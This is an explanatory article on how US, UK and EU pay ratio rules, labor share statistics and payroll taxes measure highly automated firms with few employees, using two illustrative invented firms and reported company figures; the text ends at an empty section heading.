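# Pay ratio rules, labor shares and payroll taxes when firms have almost no human workers

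## What do pay ratios, labor shares and payroll taxes measure?

A pay ratio is the annual pay of a company's chief executive divided by the pay of its median employee, the person in the middle when the company ranks everyone by pay. American public companies have to publish this ratio. The labor share, which government statisticians estimate, is the part of the value produced in a firm or a country that goes to workers as pay. A payroll tax is a tax on wages, paid by employers, employees or both, usually to fund social insurance such as public pensions. Payroll taxes bring in a large part of public revenue.

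People rarely discuss pay ratios, labor shares and payroll taxes together, and yet all three are calculated from wages. That did little harm while big companies had big payrolls. But a highly automated firm, meaning one that produces most of its output with software and machines and employs few people for its revenue, can take in a great deal of money and pay out hardly any of it as wages. A measure based on wages then covers only a small part of the business.

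### The pay ratio and the law of 2010

The US pay ratio rule comes from section 953(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law enacted in July 2010 after the 2008 crisis. The section requires public companies to disclose the median total annual pay of all employees except the chief executive, the chief executive's total annual pay, and the ratio between the two. It also defines total pay for this purpose. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had to write the detailed rule, including how a company may identify its median employee.

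The SEC's *Pay Ratio Disclosure* (2015), the rule that put the pay ratio requirement into effect, notes that neither the statute nor its legislative history states a purpose for it. *Dodd-Frank, Compensation Ratios, and the Expanding Role of Shareholders* describes the provision as an apparently late addition, made to the Senate bill in committee, with no meaningful record of debate.

The provision's sponsor, Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey, pushed for it because the gap between executives and their employees had grown so wide, according to Hirsch (2016). Hamilton (2013) reports that he also argued that how a company treats its average workers is material information for anyone deciding whether to own its shares.

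Supporters also hoped that an embarrassing ratio would make boards of directors less generous to executives, according to *The “Pay Ratio Provision” in the Dodd-Frank Act* (Shorter, 2013). The theory is that directors often owe their seats to management and don't bargain hard with the chief executive. One study that Shorter cites gives some support to this theory. It found that chief executives who sat on another company's board with a member of their own pay committee received $453,688 more on average than those who did not. But Shorter also cites the economist Steven Kaplan, who found that large-company chiefs were paid about as much relative to other highly paid groups as they had been in the early 1990s. If Kaplan is right, the market for executives works reasonably well and there is less for a pay ratio to correct.

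The SEC settled on a narrower purpose, inferring that Congress wanted to give shareholders another figure to use in the periodic votes on executive pay that the same law created. It therefore designed the ratio for judging pay within a single company and said it did not expect ratios to be comparable across companies. Business critics, including the US Chamber of Commerce, thought this showed that the ratio was of little use, since investors mostly use disclosures to compare firms.

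The disagreement about purpose matters for automated firms because a pay ratio can be adequate for judging one executive's pay package and still be a poor measure of how unequally a company's income is spread.

### The headline figure

The US pay ratio that newspapers quote most often comes from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for workers' interests. Its *CEO pay surged in 2025* puts the ratio at 325 to 1 for 2025, with average chief executive pay of $27.9 million at the 350 largest US firms. In 1965 the ratio was 21 to 1. The management writer Peter Drucker argued in the 1980s that companies should keep to 25 to 1, and later lowered that to 20 to 1.

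The 325 in the Economic Policy Institute's *CEO pay* is an average of ratios calculated separately for each firm. The numerator is the executive's "realized" pay, which consists of salary, bonus and incentive payouts, plus that year's gains from exercising stock options and from stock awards that vested (became the executive's to keep). The denominator is the average pay and benefits of full-time production and nonsupervisory workers in the industries where the firms operate. The ratios that companies publish under Dodd-Frank instead use the firm's own median employee. Because its denominator comes from industry statistics, the institute could still compute a ratio for a company that had replaced its entire staff with software.

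Executive pay, the ratio's numerator, rises and falls with the stock market. Stock made up 79 percent of realized executive pay in 2024. The ratio dropped from 408 to 1 in 2021 to 276 to 1 in 2023 as executive pay fell. The institute's 2024 ratio is 281 to 1 using realized pay, but 213 to 1 when it values stock on the day the company grants it.

The AFL-CIO, the US federation of trade unions, reports a ratio of 312 to 1 for S&P 500 chief executives in 2025, up from 285 to 1, according to HR Reporter's *Including Elon Musk, average S&P 500 CEO pay explodes to $340.1 million*. That ratio excludes Musk, whose inclusion raises average chief executive pay in the index from $22.8 million to $340.1 million. Such distortion by a single outlier is the standard reason for preferring medians to averages. An Associated Press survey, summarized in Business Report's *CEO compensation grows 6% as worker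 pay gap widens*, found that a typical chief executive's package was $17.7 million in 2025 and the median S&P 500 employee earned $89,744. Dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly 197 to 1. Estimates of the American pay ratio therefore range from about 200 to 325 to 1, depending on whose pay is compared and how stock is valued.

### Value added and the labor share

A pay ratio compares two people on the same payroll. To measure how workers as a group fare relative to owners, economists start from value added, a firm's revenue minus what it buys from other firms. A bakery that sells a loaf for $5 and spends $2 on flour and electricity adds $3 of value. Economists subtract these purchases because the flour is already part of the miller's output, and adding up both firms' full sales would count it twice.

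The labor share is the part of value added that workers receive. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share*, the official American figure is total compensation, including benefits, divided by gross value added in the "nonfarm business sector", which covers about three quarters of the economy. Because total compensation combines everyone's pay, from the cleaner's to the chief executive's, the labor share doesn't measure inequality between workers. The pay ratio does measure inequality between two employees, but it leaves out owners' income except for what they draw as pay.

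A self-employed shopkeeper's income is partly a wage for hours worked and partly a return on the money invested in the shop, and no record separates the two. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour for their work as employees in their sector. This assumption is rough, and for much of the 1980s it implied that business owners earned a negative return on their capital.

The labor share long seemed stable. In 1939, Keynes called its stability "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. The share has since fallen, especially after 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The index in the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell another 0.7 percent in the third quarter, which implies a share of about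 52.4 percent.

The other 47 or 48 percent goes to business owners as profits, interest or rent, except for the part that covers depreciation, the value that machines and computers lose each year as they wear out or become obsolete. Scheid (2026) gives the usual short answer, which leaves out depreciation and assigns the whole amount to owners. Because a firm needs some of its output just to make up for depreciation, some researchers subtract it and work with net value added. The Bureau says the choice depends on the question. Net value added suits someone asking how much workers get of what is available to consume, and gross value added suits someone asking whether pay keeps up with productivity. The two can differ greatly in a firm full of fast-aging computers.

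### Capital income, normal returns and economic rent

Capital income is income from owning things: profits, dividends, interest, rent and capital gains. Economists divide it in a way that company accounts do not, and most arguments about how to tax automated firms depend on that division.

Suppose investors will put $100 million into a data center only if they expect it to earn at least $8 million a year after all costs. That $8 million is the normal return. If the data center earns $30 million a year because no competitor can get permission to build nearby, the extra $22 million is economic rent, which means any return above the normal one. Land is the classic source of it. The investors would have built for $8 million, so a government could tax much of the $22 million without stopping the project, but a tax that cut into the $8 million might stop it.

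In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) define rents as "returns above what is necessary to induce an activity". In an economy that runs on AI, they expect to find rents in land, radio spectrum rights, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly profits. They concede that true rents are hard to tell from normal returns in practice. A firm's books report profit as one figure and don't show the return that investors would have accepted.

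Wages can include rent too. The Economic Policy Institute argues that much of chief executives' pay is rent. Chief executives made 7.5 times as much as the top 0.1 percent of earners in 2023, compared with an average of 2.6 times between 1965 and 1978, and the institute thinks skill cannot explain the difference. Kaplan's findings suggest otherwise. Either way, the official statistics count all of that pay as labor income.

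### Payroll taxes

A tax base is what a government taxes. The base of a payroll tax is wages, which excludes the profit, interest and depreciation in a firm's value added. This exclusion matters because payroll taxes supply about 36 percent of US federal tax revenue, according to Korinek and Lockwood. Individual income taxes supply another 49 percent, and only about a fifth of that comes from business and investment income. The rest comes mostly from wages and retirement income. Adding four fifths of the 49 percent to the 36 percent gives Korinek and Lockwood's estimate that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor. Many other rich countries also collect a lot through value-added tax, a tax on household spending, but the US federal government has no equivalent.

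Payroll tax revenue and the labor share both depend on the total wage bill. The pay ratio depends only on top pay and median pay, not on the number of employees. If a company dismissed half its staff evenly across every pay grade, it would pay far less payroll tax, but its median pay would barely change.

### Two invented firms

Made-up accounts for two firms help distinguish these measures. Firm A is a conventional company. Firm B sells just as much but does nearly all its work with AI. It rents compute, the computing power used to run AI models, and pays AI companies for access to the models.

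| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| Ordinary inputs bought from other firms | $200m | $100m |
| Compute and model access | none | $350m |
| **Value added** | **$800m** | **$550m** |
| Wages | $600m | $10m |
| Depreciation | $50m | $140m |
| Profit | $150m | $400m |
| Number of workers | 5,000 | 20 |
| Chief executive's pay | $12m | $1m |
| Median worker's pay | $100,000 | $450,000 |

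In each column, wages, depreciation and profit add up to value added. The wage line includes the chief executive's pay, and profit is before corporate income tax. Neither firm has debt, so neither pays interest. Firm B's founder owns 40 percent of its shares.

Firm A is meant to be ordinary. Its median worker earns a little more than the $89,744 reported in the Associated Press survey of the S&P 500, and its chief executive earns somewhat less than the typical S&P 500 chief executive. Firm B's twenty people are highly paid specialists. Its biggest bill by far is the $350 million for compute and models. This is an input, like the bakery's flour, so it is subtracted from revenue before value added is divided between workers and owners. The AI and cloud companies that receive the money count it as revenue, and any wages it supports are on their payrolls.

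The accounts do not show how much of Firm B's $400 million is normal return and how much is rent. Calculating the split requires knowing how much capital the owners invested and the minimum return they would have accepted.

"Almost no workers" can describe a firm with a few hundred employees and billions in revenue, or one with twenty employees, like Firm B. Korinek and Lockwood consider the extreme case of firms with no workers, a hypothetical in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus. Such a company would have no wages to tax and, because of the reinvestment, little taxable profit.

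## Which firms must publish a pay ratio, and how is it calculated?

Whether a company with twenty employees must publish a pay ratio depends mostly on where it is. The United States bases the duty on stock market value and revenue, so a large public company with a tiny staff normally has to publish. The United Kingdom and the European Union set minimum headcounts, both above twenty. Many American companies already have no employees at all, and they are a separate case.

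### Which American companies the rule covers

The US rule is Item 402(u) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose besides their financial statements. It applies to companies that must report executive pay in their annual reports, registration statements or proxy statements (the documents shareholders receive before the annual vote). A private company that has sold no securities to the public doesn't file these documents, so it doesn't have to publish a ratio, whatever its size.

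Some public companies are also exempt. A summary in The National Law Review lists smaller reporting companies, emerging growth companies, registered investment companies such as mutual funds, foreign private issuers, and Canadian companies that file under a cross-border arrangement. A foreign private issuer is, roughly, a company organized abroad, unless Americans mostly own and run it.

A smaller reporting company has a public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) below $250 million, or below $700 million if its revenue is under $100 million. An emerging growth company is one that listed recently. It loses that status if its revenue passes about $1.25 billion, or if its market value exceeds $700 million after at least a year on the market, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies* (2026).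 When the SEC adopted the rule, it estimated that 3,571 of the roughly 7,619 annual reports filed in a year would have to include a ratio.

None of these limits depends on the number of employees. Firm B, the invented company with twenty workers, has $1 billion in revenue and $400 million in profit. At ten times its profit, it would be worth $4 billion, and since its founder owns 40 percent, its float would be $2.4 billion. If it listed its shares today, its revenue would be low enough for the emerging growth exemption. After about a year, it would lose that exemption because of its market value and would have to start publishing its pay ratio.

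### Who counts as an employee

Item 402(u) defines an employee as an individual who works for the company or one of its consolidated subsidiaries (those whose accounts the parent merges into its own). Part-time, seasonal and temporary staff all count. Software is not an individual, so the calculation excludes AI systems, however much of the work they do.

The company counts its staff on one date of its choice in the last three months of its financial year. A company that closes a call center in October can pick a date in December and leave the call center's staff out.

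Employees abroad also count, with two exceptions. A company may leave out staff in a country whose privacy law prevents it from collecting the data, but it must first seek relief from that law, and it must file a lawyer's opinion. It may also leave out all its foreign staff if they make up no more than 5 percent of its workforce. If they make up more, it may leave out foreign staff equal to at most 5 percent of its workforce, and it must leave out all its staff in any country it excludes.

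The SEC excludes contractors and leased workers from the pay ratio if an unaffiliated firm employs them and sets their pay, because companies generally don't control what such workers earn. The rule left unclear whether other workers count, such as a freelance programmer who has no employer. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Pay Ratio Disclosure* (2017) resolved this by letting companies apply a widely recognized test that they already use to classify workers under tax or employment law.

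The median includes cleaners on the company's payroll but not those sent by a contractor. A company that contracts out its lowest-paid jobs raises its median pay and lowers its ratio, even if nobody's pay changes.

### Finding the median employee

Companies calculate executives' total pay with a detailed SEC formula that they don't normally apply to other staff. To find the median employee under Item 402(u), a company can instead rank its employees, or a statistical sample of them, by a simpler measure, such as pay shown in payroll or tax records. It then applies the full formula only to the employee in the middle. Firm A's chief executive earns $12 million and its median worker $100,000, so it would publish a ratio of 120 to 1.

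This shortcut can select an unrepresentative employee at companies that pay many people in shares, because the 2017 guidance allows a company to use records that leave out equity awards, even widely distributed ones. An engineer with a middling salary might have an unusually large stock award that appears only when the company applies the full formula. The company may then substitute another employee who ranked close by on the original measure, but it must disclose the switch. The SEC also said it would not take enforcement action over an imprecise ratio if the company had a reasonable basis for it and acted in good faith.

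A company must identify its median employee only once every three years, although it must update that person's pay every year. It has to search again sooner if it reasonably believes that changes in its workforce or pay arrangements would significantly change the ratio. Layoffs spread evenly across the pay grades may not have that effect, so the company can often keep using the same person. If software replaces an entire low-paid department, the median moves and the company has to search again.

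The rule forbids companies to convert part-time pay to a full-time equivalent, so a half-time clerk who earns $20,000 is counted at $20,000. A company may annualize the pay of a permanent employee who joined in June, but not that of a seasonal worker. It may also adjust foreign pay for the local cost of living if it also publishes the unadjusted ratio.

In a very small company, the published median can reveal what an identifiable employee earns. If Firm B's twenty people include the chief executive, the median is the pay of the tenth-highest-paid of the other nineteen. In a company with a chief executive and one other employee, the median would be that employee's pay. The SEC tells companies not to disclose personal information about the median employee other than their pay.

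### What counts as pay

Total pay consists of salary, bonuses, incentive payouts, stock and options valued on the day they are granted, growth in pension entitlements, and other benefits. The Economic Policy Institute's headline ratio uses realized pay instead.

Companies may include the value of health insurance and similar plans in pay if they offer them to all staff on equal terms and also include them for the chief executive. Adding the same amount to both pay figures lowers the ratio. If Firm A's health plan is worth $20,000 a person, including it cuts the ratio from 120 to about 100.

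The pay ratio excludes dividends on shares the chief executive already owns and any rise in the price of those shares. If Firm B's founder is also its chief executive, the ratio counts only the founder's $1 million of pay, not the founder's $160 million share of the year's pre-tax profit.

### Public companies that already have no employees

Real estate investment trusts (REITs) own property and pass most of the income on to their shareholders. Master limited partnerships are publicly traded partnerships, mostly in pipelines and energy. Many firms of both types have no employees. A related company, often the sponsor that set them up, runs them under a service agreement and employs everyone who does the work.

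*Pay Ratio Not Applicable to Certain Externally-Managed Issuers*, by the lawyers Eppert and O'Leary, explains that an externally managed issuer may have no pay ratio to disclose. The rule requires the median pay of people who work for the issuer or its consolidated subsidiaries. If no one does, there is no median from which to calculate a ratio.

The difficult step is showing that the firm has no employees. The rule's explicit exclusion for outside workers applies when an *unaffiliated* firm employs them, and the manager of a REIT or partnership is usually an affiliate. The lawyers therefore base their conclusion on the basic definition of an employee and on a firm's freedom to use a test from another area of law. The SEC said in its 2017 guidance that it had not meant the exclusion to be the only basis for deciding who is an employee.

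The usual test for who employs a worker is who controls them, a rule that federal tax law borrows from the common law of agency. Eppert and O'Leary describe the typical arrangement in which an issuer has no employees under this test. Its audited accounts and annual report show none. A company above it in the ownership structure, such as the general partner, manages it under contract, hires the workers and issues their tax forms. They still advise issuers to have counsel read the service and secondment agreements, because careless wording could accidentally make the issuer the legal employer.

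This is a law firm's cautious opinion, and it covers "some" externally managed issuers. But the SEC reasoned similarly in 2015 about business development companies, listed funds that lend to and invest in smaller businesses. It applied the rule only to those that pay their own employees, and noted that the fund's investment adviser generally pays the staff instead.

An automated company could copy the arrangement. Suppose Firm B's founder moved all twenty people into a separate management company, and Firm B paid it a fee. Firm B would keep the customers, the computers and the profit but have no employees, so by the lawyers' reasoning it would have no ratio to publish either. The twenty people would do the same work for the same pay, and the management company would owe the payroll tax on their wages.

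The management company would have to stay outside Firm B's consolidated accounts, because the pay ratio includes employees of consolidated subsidiaries. Firm B would also have to let the management company direct the staff, or a court might decide that Firm B was their employer. Buying work from an independent AI company carries much less of this risk, because the AI company employs its engineers and sets their pay, and the customer doesn't supervise them.

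A company with even one employee besides its chief executive still has a median employee, so the rule applies as usual. To avoid the rule entirely, the company would have to move every employee except the chief executive out of the firm.

### Headcount thresholds in the UK and the EU

British regulations made in 2018 require a quoted company to publish pay ratios if it has, on average, more than 250 employees in the UK. A quoted company is registered in the UK and has shares on a major stock exchange. A parent company counts the UK staff of its whole group. The company compares its chief executive's pay with that of three UK employees, at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and scales part-time pay up to a full-time equivalent. It must also explain any change in the median ratio from the year before, including whether a change in its employment model caused it. This explanation would be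 useful for an automating firm, but the duty to give it ends when the UK staff falls to 250.

The EU's pay ratio is part of its sustainability reporting standards. A company divides the pay of its highest-paid person, who need not be the chief executive, by the median pay of everyone else. It may omit the ratio if it judges the information immaterial. The EU's rule covers private companies as well as listed ones, so it is broader than the American and British rules.

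The EU's size test changed in early 2026. Under the 2022 directive, a company was large enough if it met two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than €50 million in revenue, or more than €25 million in assets. A European company like Firm B would have qualified on revenue and assets alone. For financial years from 2027, the amended directive requires both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in revenue. The EU made the change to spare smaller businesses the cost of reporting, but it also exempts companies with 1,000 or fewer employees, whatever their revenue.

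| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Public, above the size limits | Quoted | Listed and private |
| Minimum headcount | None, but there must be a median employee | More than 250 in the UK | More than 1,000 |
| Whose pay is on top | Chief executive | Chief executive | Highest-paid person |
| Compared with | Median employee, worldwide | UK employees at three percentiles | Median employee |
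| Firm A (5,000 workers) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Firm B (20 workers) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The last two rows assume that each firm is based and listed in the place named, has all its workers there, and has been public long enough to lose any exemption for new companies.

### The SEC's proposals of 2026

The American rule may soon cover far fewer companies. On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed dividing public companies into two main classes, large accelerated filers and non-accelerated filers. A large accelerated filer would need a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and at least five years of public reporting. All other companies would be non-accelerated filers and would no longer have to publish a pay ratio. According to Davis Polk, the SEC estimates that about 81 percent of companies would be exempt.

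Nearly all companies in the S&P 500 and the mid-sized S&P 400 would still have to publish their pay ratios, according to the pay consultants Kesner and Weinstein (2026) in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes*. But a newly listed company of any size would be exempt for five years.

The same proposal would free non-accelerated filers from holding advisory shareholder votes on executive pay, known as "say on pay" votes. In 2015 the SEC justified the pay ratio as information for those votes, so at these companies the ratio would no longer be required or serve its official purpose. Kesner and Weinstein expect many companies to drop the ratio but keep some other disclosures that investors want.

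A separate rulemaking covers the content of pay disclosure. The SEC sent a draft to the White House for review on August 26 (Goodwin, *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review*, 2026) and published it on November 13. The SEC (2026) says the draft would narrow the group of employees from which companies identify the median. The release, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (SEC, 2026), covers this change under headings on full-time employees and US employees.

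If the SEC counts only full-time staff in the United States, the median will rise at companies that employ many part-timers or low-paid workers abroad, and their ratios will fall. A highly automated company whose few remaining low-paid jobs are overseas would look more equal than it does now. The change might also face a legal objection, because the Dodd-Frank Act refers to the median of "all employees". The SEC exempted some foreign staff in 2015, but only within narrow limits.

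Neither proposal had changed companies' duties by mid-November. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), a client note of November 18, advises companies to prepare their 2027 proxy statements under the existing rules. Comments on the November proposal are due 60 days after its official publication. If the SEC adopts it in 2027, companies whose financial year is the calendar year could use the new rules in 2028 and would have to use them in 2029.

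### The arguments for and against cutting back

The SEC argues for looser pay disclosure rules on grounds of cost and clarity. It wants more companies to list their shares and stay listed, after the number of listed American companies fell from over 8,000 in 1996 to roughly 4,000 in 2024. Allwork.Space's *U.S. SEC Moves to Loosen Executive Pay Disclosure Rules* (2025) quotes a complaint that a company with a float of $250 million faces the same requirements as one 100 times its size. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called Item 402 as a whole "a Frankenstein monster" (Ho, 2026, *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures*). He argues that the volume of detail can obscure what investors need. Business groups agree, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Commends SEC Executive Compensation Rulemaking* (2026) calls the November proposal "long overdue".

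In 2015 the SEC estimated that the pay ratio would cost the average company $368,159 in the first year, and it assumed that later years would cost about 40 percent as much. Most of that expense comes from gathering pay data across many countries and payroll systems. A company with twenty employees could find its median pay from one short list, so the cost argument for an exemption is weakest for the highly automated firms that the May proposal would also exempt.

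Morrison Foerster reports that investors view the current rules more favorably than companies do but, like companies, find the disclosures repetitive and have trouble following a stock award from grant to payout. The SEC received more than 1,000 form letters in favor of keeping or strengthening pay disclosure. One version said the ratio helps people support companies that treat their employees well. Another, which arrived 94 times, suggested that companies burdened by the rules could simplify their executives' pay, according to Ho. Form letters are evidence of organized support, but they don't show that investors use the ratio when they vote or trade.

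The law professor Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but opposes the May proposal as drafted. He argues that Congress created emerging growth status as a temporary accommodation for new companies, and that the SEC would make reduced disclosure the permanent default. He also doubts that the SEC has the authority to do this. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political significance, and exempting four fifths of public companies from much of the regime Congress built for them may be such a decision. The Dodd-Frank Act itself exempts only emerging growth companies from the pay ratio requirement.

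Although Firm B is worth $4 billion, the May proposal would exempt it from publishing a ratio for its first five years on the market. It would then have to start, because its founder holds 40 percent of the shares and its float of $2.4 billion is above the limit. If the founder held 60 percent, the float would be $1.6 billion, and the firm would remain exempt for as long as its float stayed below the limit.

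## What happens to the ratio when a firm replaces its workers?

When a company automates its low-paid jobs, its pay ratio usually falls, even if pay stays the same for everyone who remains. This is because removing low earners from the payroll raises the median pay.

Suppose a company has 900 service workers on $40,000 a year, 100 engineers on $250,000 and a chief executive on $10 million. The median employee is a service worker, so the ratio is $10 million divided by $40,000, or 250 to 1. The company then buys software that does the work of 850 service workers and lays them off, leaving 50 service workers and 100 engineers. The median employee is now an engineer, and the ratio is 40 to 1.

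The chief executive and everyone who kept a job earn the same as before, although the ratio now makes the company look far more equal. The payroll has shrunk from $71 million to $37 million, so the chief executive's share of it has grown from 14 to 27 percent. The $34 million cut from the payroll goes to the software supplier and the shareholders, and the ratio doesn't count those payments.

The fall is also abrupt. The ratio stays at 250 through the first 799 layoffs, because the 101 remaining service workers still outnumber the engineers. After two more layoffs, the engineers are the majority and the ratio is 40. Real companies have more than two pay grades, so their median pay would rise more gradually. Using average pay would also smooth out the drop, but the ratio would still fall from 164 to 56.

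Automation can also push the ratio up, depending on whose jobs it replaces. Suppose the company had started with 600 engineers and 400 service workers at the same two pay levels, for a ratio of 40 to 1. If software that writes code replaced 300 of the engineers, service workers would become the majority and the ratio would rise to 250 to 1.

### Outsourcing the same jobs

Suppose the first company keeps the 850 service workers' jobs but moves them to an independent contractor. The US rule generally doesn't count a contractor's workers, so the ratio again falls from 250 to 40, even if the service workers sit at the same desks and nobody's pay changes. If the contractor pays them the same $40,000 and its own chief executive earns $1 million, the contractor's ratio is 25 to 1.

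After outsourcing, 850 people still earn wages for this work, but after automation they don't. A reader who saw only the two ratios couldn't tell which had happened.

At delivery and ride-hailing companies, the pay ratio can depend heavily on which workers are counted. Truthdig's *Who's Against San Francisco's Overpaid Executive Tax?*, an analysis by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, looks at the delivery company DoorDash. Its chief executive, Tony Xu, received $431,864 in 2025, 12 times the company's median pay of $36,373. That median excludes the couriers, about 9 million people who together earned a little over $20 billion from DoorDash deliveries that year, or roughly $2,222 each.

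If the couriers counted as employees, the median employee would be a courier, because couriers would vastly outnumber everyone else. With a median of $2,222, the ratio would be about 194 to 1. Many couriers presumably work only a few hours a week, so $2,222 doesn't show what a full-time courier earns, but the American rule doesn't scale up part-time pay. Uber reports a ratio of 360 to 1, with a median of $98,826. Truthdig cites an estimate that drivers earn about $27,144 a year before fuel and maintenance. With that as the median, Uber's ratio would be around 1,300 to 1.

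### The ratios of Firm A and Firm B

Firm A, the conventional company, has a ratio of 120 to 1. Firm B pays its founder $1 million for running the company and its median worker $450,000, so its ratio is about 2 to 1, far below Peter Drucker's limit.

The ratio leaves out the founder's $160 million share of the profit, which is about 356 times the median worker's pay. The federal corporate tax of 21 percent would reduce that share to about $126 million, still 281 times the median. The founder might leave most of the money in the business instead of taking it as dividends, but it would still belong to the founder, who could turn it into cash by selling shares.

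### Six real companies

No company in the next table is close to having no workers. Alphabet, Google's parent, had about 190,820 employees at the end of 2025. But several of the companies earn very large profits with well-paid staff, and several have founders with large stakes, so they are a fair test of whether Firm B's figures are realistic.

The figures come from NVIDIA's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) and Tesla's amendment to its annual report (2026), except those for Gap and DoorDash, which come from Truthdig. Nvidia's figures cover the year to January 2026, and the rest cover 2025.

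| Company | Chief executive | Executive pay | Median pay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | Tony Xu (co-founder) | $431,864 | $36,373 | 12 to 1 |
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | $10.9m | $310,826 | 35 to 1 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg (founder) | $25.1m | $388,200 | 65 to 1 |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang (co-founder) | $36.3m | $282,050 | 129 to 1 |
| Gap | Richard Dickson | $17.2m | $10,170 | 1,690 to 1 |
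| Tesla | Elon Musk | $158.4bn | $62,786 | 2,522,203 to 1 |

Huang's pay is about twice Dickson's, but Gap's ratio is 13 times Nvidia's because Gap's median employee earns much less. Gap is a clothing retailer with a large store staff, and its median employee probably works part-time. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them, so most of the factory workers who make its products are not its employees. If Gap closed its shops, sold online from automated warehouses and kept a head office where the median employee earned $100,000, its ratio would drop to 172 to 1 with Dickson's pay unchanged.

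Nvidia's figure is also less current than it looks because the company reused the median employee it had picked from its January 2024 staff list, as the rule allows. Nvidia warns that other companies' ratios may not be comparable with its own.

The timing and valuation of stock awards can affect the ratio as much as the workforce does. Huang's reported pay fell by 27 percent in a year when Nvidia's profit rose by 65 percent, although the board had raised the target value of his pay package by 11 percent. The reported value depends on the share price on the day of the grant, which was lower than the average price the board had used. Older awards worth $141 million vested the same year. If those are counted instead of the new grants, Huang received about 542 times the median employee's reported pay. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the median employee's stock will have gained value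 too.

Alphabet gives Pichai large stock awards only every few years. His salary has been $2 million since 2020, according to Alphabet (2026). His reported pay was $226 million in 2022 and between $8 million and $11 million in each of the next three years, so the ratio of 35 to 1 describes a year without an award. His pay averaged about $64 million over the four years, or 206 times the 2025 median. Peers (2026) reported in *Sundar Pichai’s Near-Billionaire Status; Oracle in Spotlight* that the company awarded him several new grants in March 2026, which vest over three years. The next ratio should therefore be much higher.

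Amazon's pay gap also swings from year to year. Mission Local reports that Amazon had the smallest gap in 2025 among the companies that the Institute for Policy Studies examined, but that its highest-paid executive in 2024 made 922 times the median. The institute suggests a five-year rolling average, which would smooth out these swings.

### Tesla's 2.5 million to 1

The CEO pay in Tesla's ratio consists entirely of two stock awards to Elon Musk. One, worth $26.1 billion when granted, replaced a 2018 award that a court had canceled. Delaware's supreme court restored the 2018 award in December 2025, and Musk forfeited the replacement in April 2026. Without the replacement, the ratio would be about 2.1 million to 1.

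The other award accounts for the remaining $132.3 billion, a value that assumes Musk will meet every condition. The award has twelve equal blocks of shares. To earn the first, he must get Tesla's market value to $2 trillion and reach one of twelve operational milestones. The last block requires a market value of $8.5 trillion and all twelve milestones, which include delivering a million robots and putting a million driverless taxis into commercial operation. He had earned none of the blocks when Tesla filed the figures, and any shares he earns won't vest until at least seven and a half years after the grant.

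Electrek (2026) points out that the reported $158 billion is more than Tesla's revenue for the year, $94 billion, and all the profit the company has ever made. Tesla could only promise such a sum in shares, which leave the other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

Tesla argues that there may be "a significant disconnect" between reported pay and what Musk receives, and it publishes a second ratio based on realized pay, which is 0.00 to 1. The official ratio for 2024 would also have been zero, since Musk's reported pay that year was nil. It rose from zero to 2.5 million in a single year and could return to zero if the board grants no new award. Musk's pay also distorts national figures. Gruenberg (2026), in *Paywatch*, reports that including him raises the AFL-CIO's average ratio from 312 to 5,387.

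### Founders with low salaries

Zuckerberg's salary is $1 a year, and he gets no bonus or stock awards. Most of the $25.1 million that Meta reports as his pay is the cost of his personal security and private flights. Meta's ratio of 65 to 1 therefore mostly compares those costs with a well-paid employee's salary and stock. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and now its executive chair, had reported pay of $1,681,840 in 2025, including $1.6 million for security.

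These founders' income comes from their shares. The proxy statements give their holdings and the companies' net profit, and Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026) gives its share counts. One can use these figures to calculate each founder's part of the profit, as with Firm B, though here the profit is after tax.

| Founder | Stake | Share of net profit | Multiple of median pay | Company's published ratio |
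|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 13.5% | $8.1bn | 21,000 | 65 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 3.3% | $4.0bn | 14,200 | 129 |
| Larry Page, Alphabet | 3.2% | $4.3bn | 13,700 | 35 |
| Sergey Brin, Alphabet | 3.0% | $3.9bn | 12,600 | 35 |

Huang's stake includes his family's trusts but not his charitable foundation. Page's and Brin's stakes are minimums, because Alphabet's ownership table omits its non-voting shares. Neither Page nor Brin is chief executive now, so the ratio would exclude their income even if it counted everything the chief executive earned. The multiple of 356 for Firm B's founder is modest compared with these.

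Huang receives only a small part of his share of Nvidia's profit as cash. Nvidia pays a quarterly dividend of one cent per share, or about $32 million a year on his holding, slightly less than his reported pay of $36 million. NVIDIA (2026) reports returning $41.1 billion to shareholders over the year, and nearly all of that must have gone on buying back its own shares, which gives each remaining share a larger claim on the company. Shareholders also gain when the share price rises. Their return for the year was about 31 percent, which on Huang's holding is a gain of roughly $36 billion, about a thousand times his reported pay.

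When a firm's chief executive is a modestly paid founder, the ratio can also obscure high pay among other managers. DoorDash's president, Prabir Adarkar, received $15.7 million in 2025, about 431 times the median employee's pay. The American rule excludes him because he isn't chief executive, but the EU's would include him.

### What the ratio still shows

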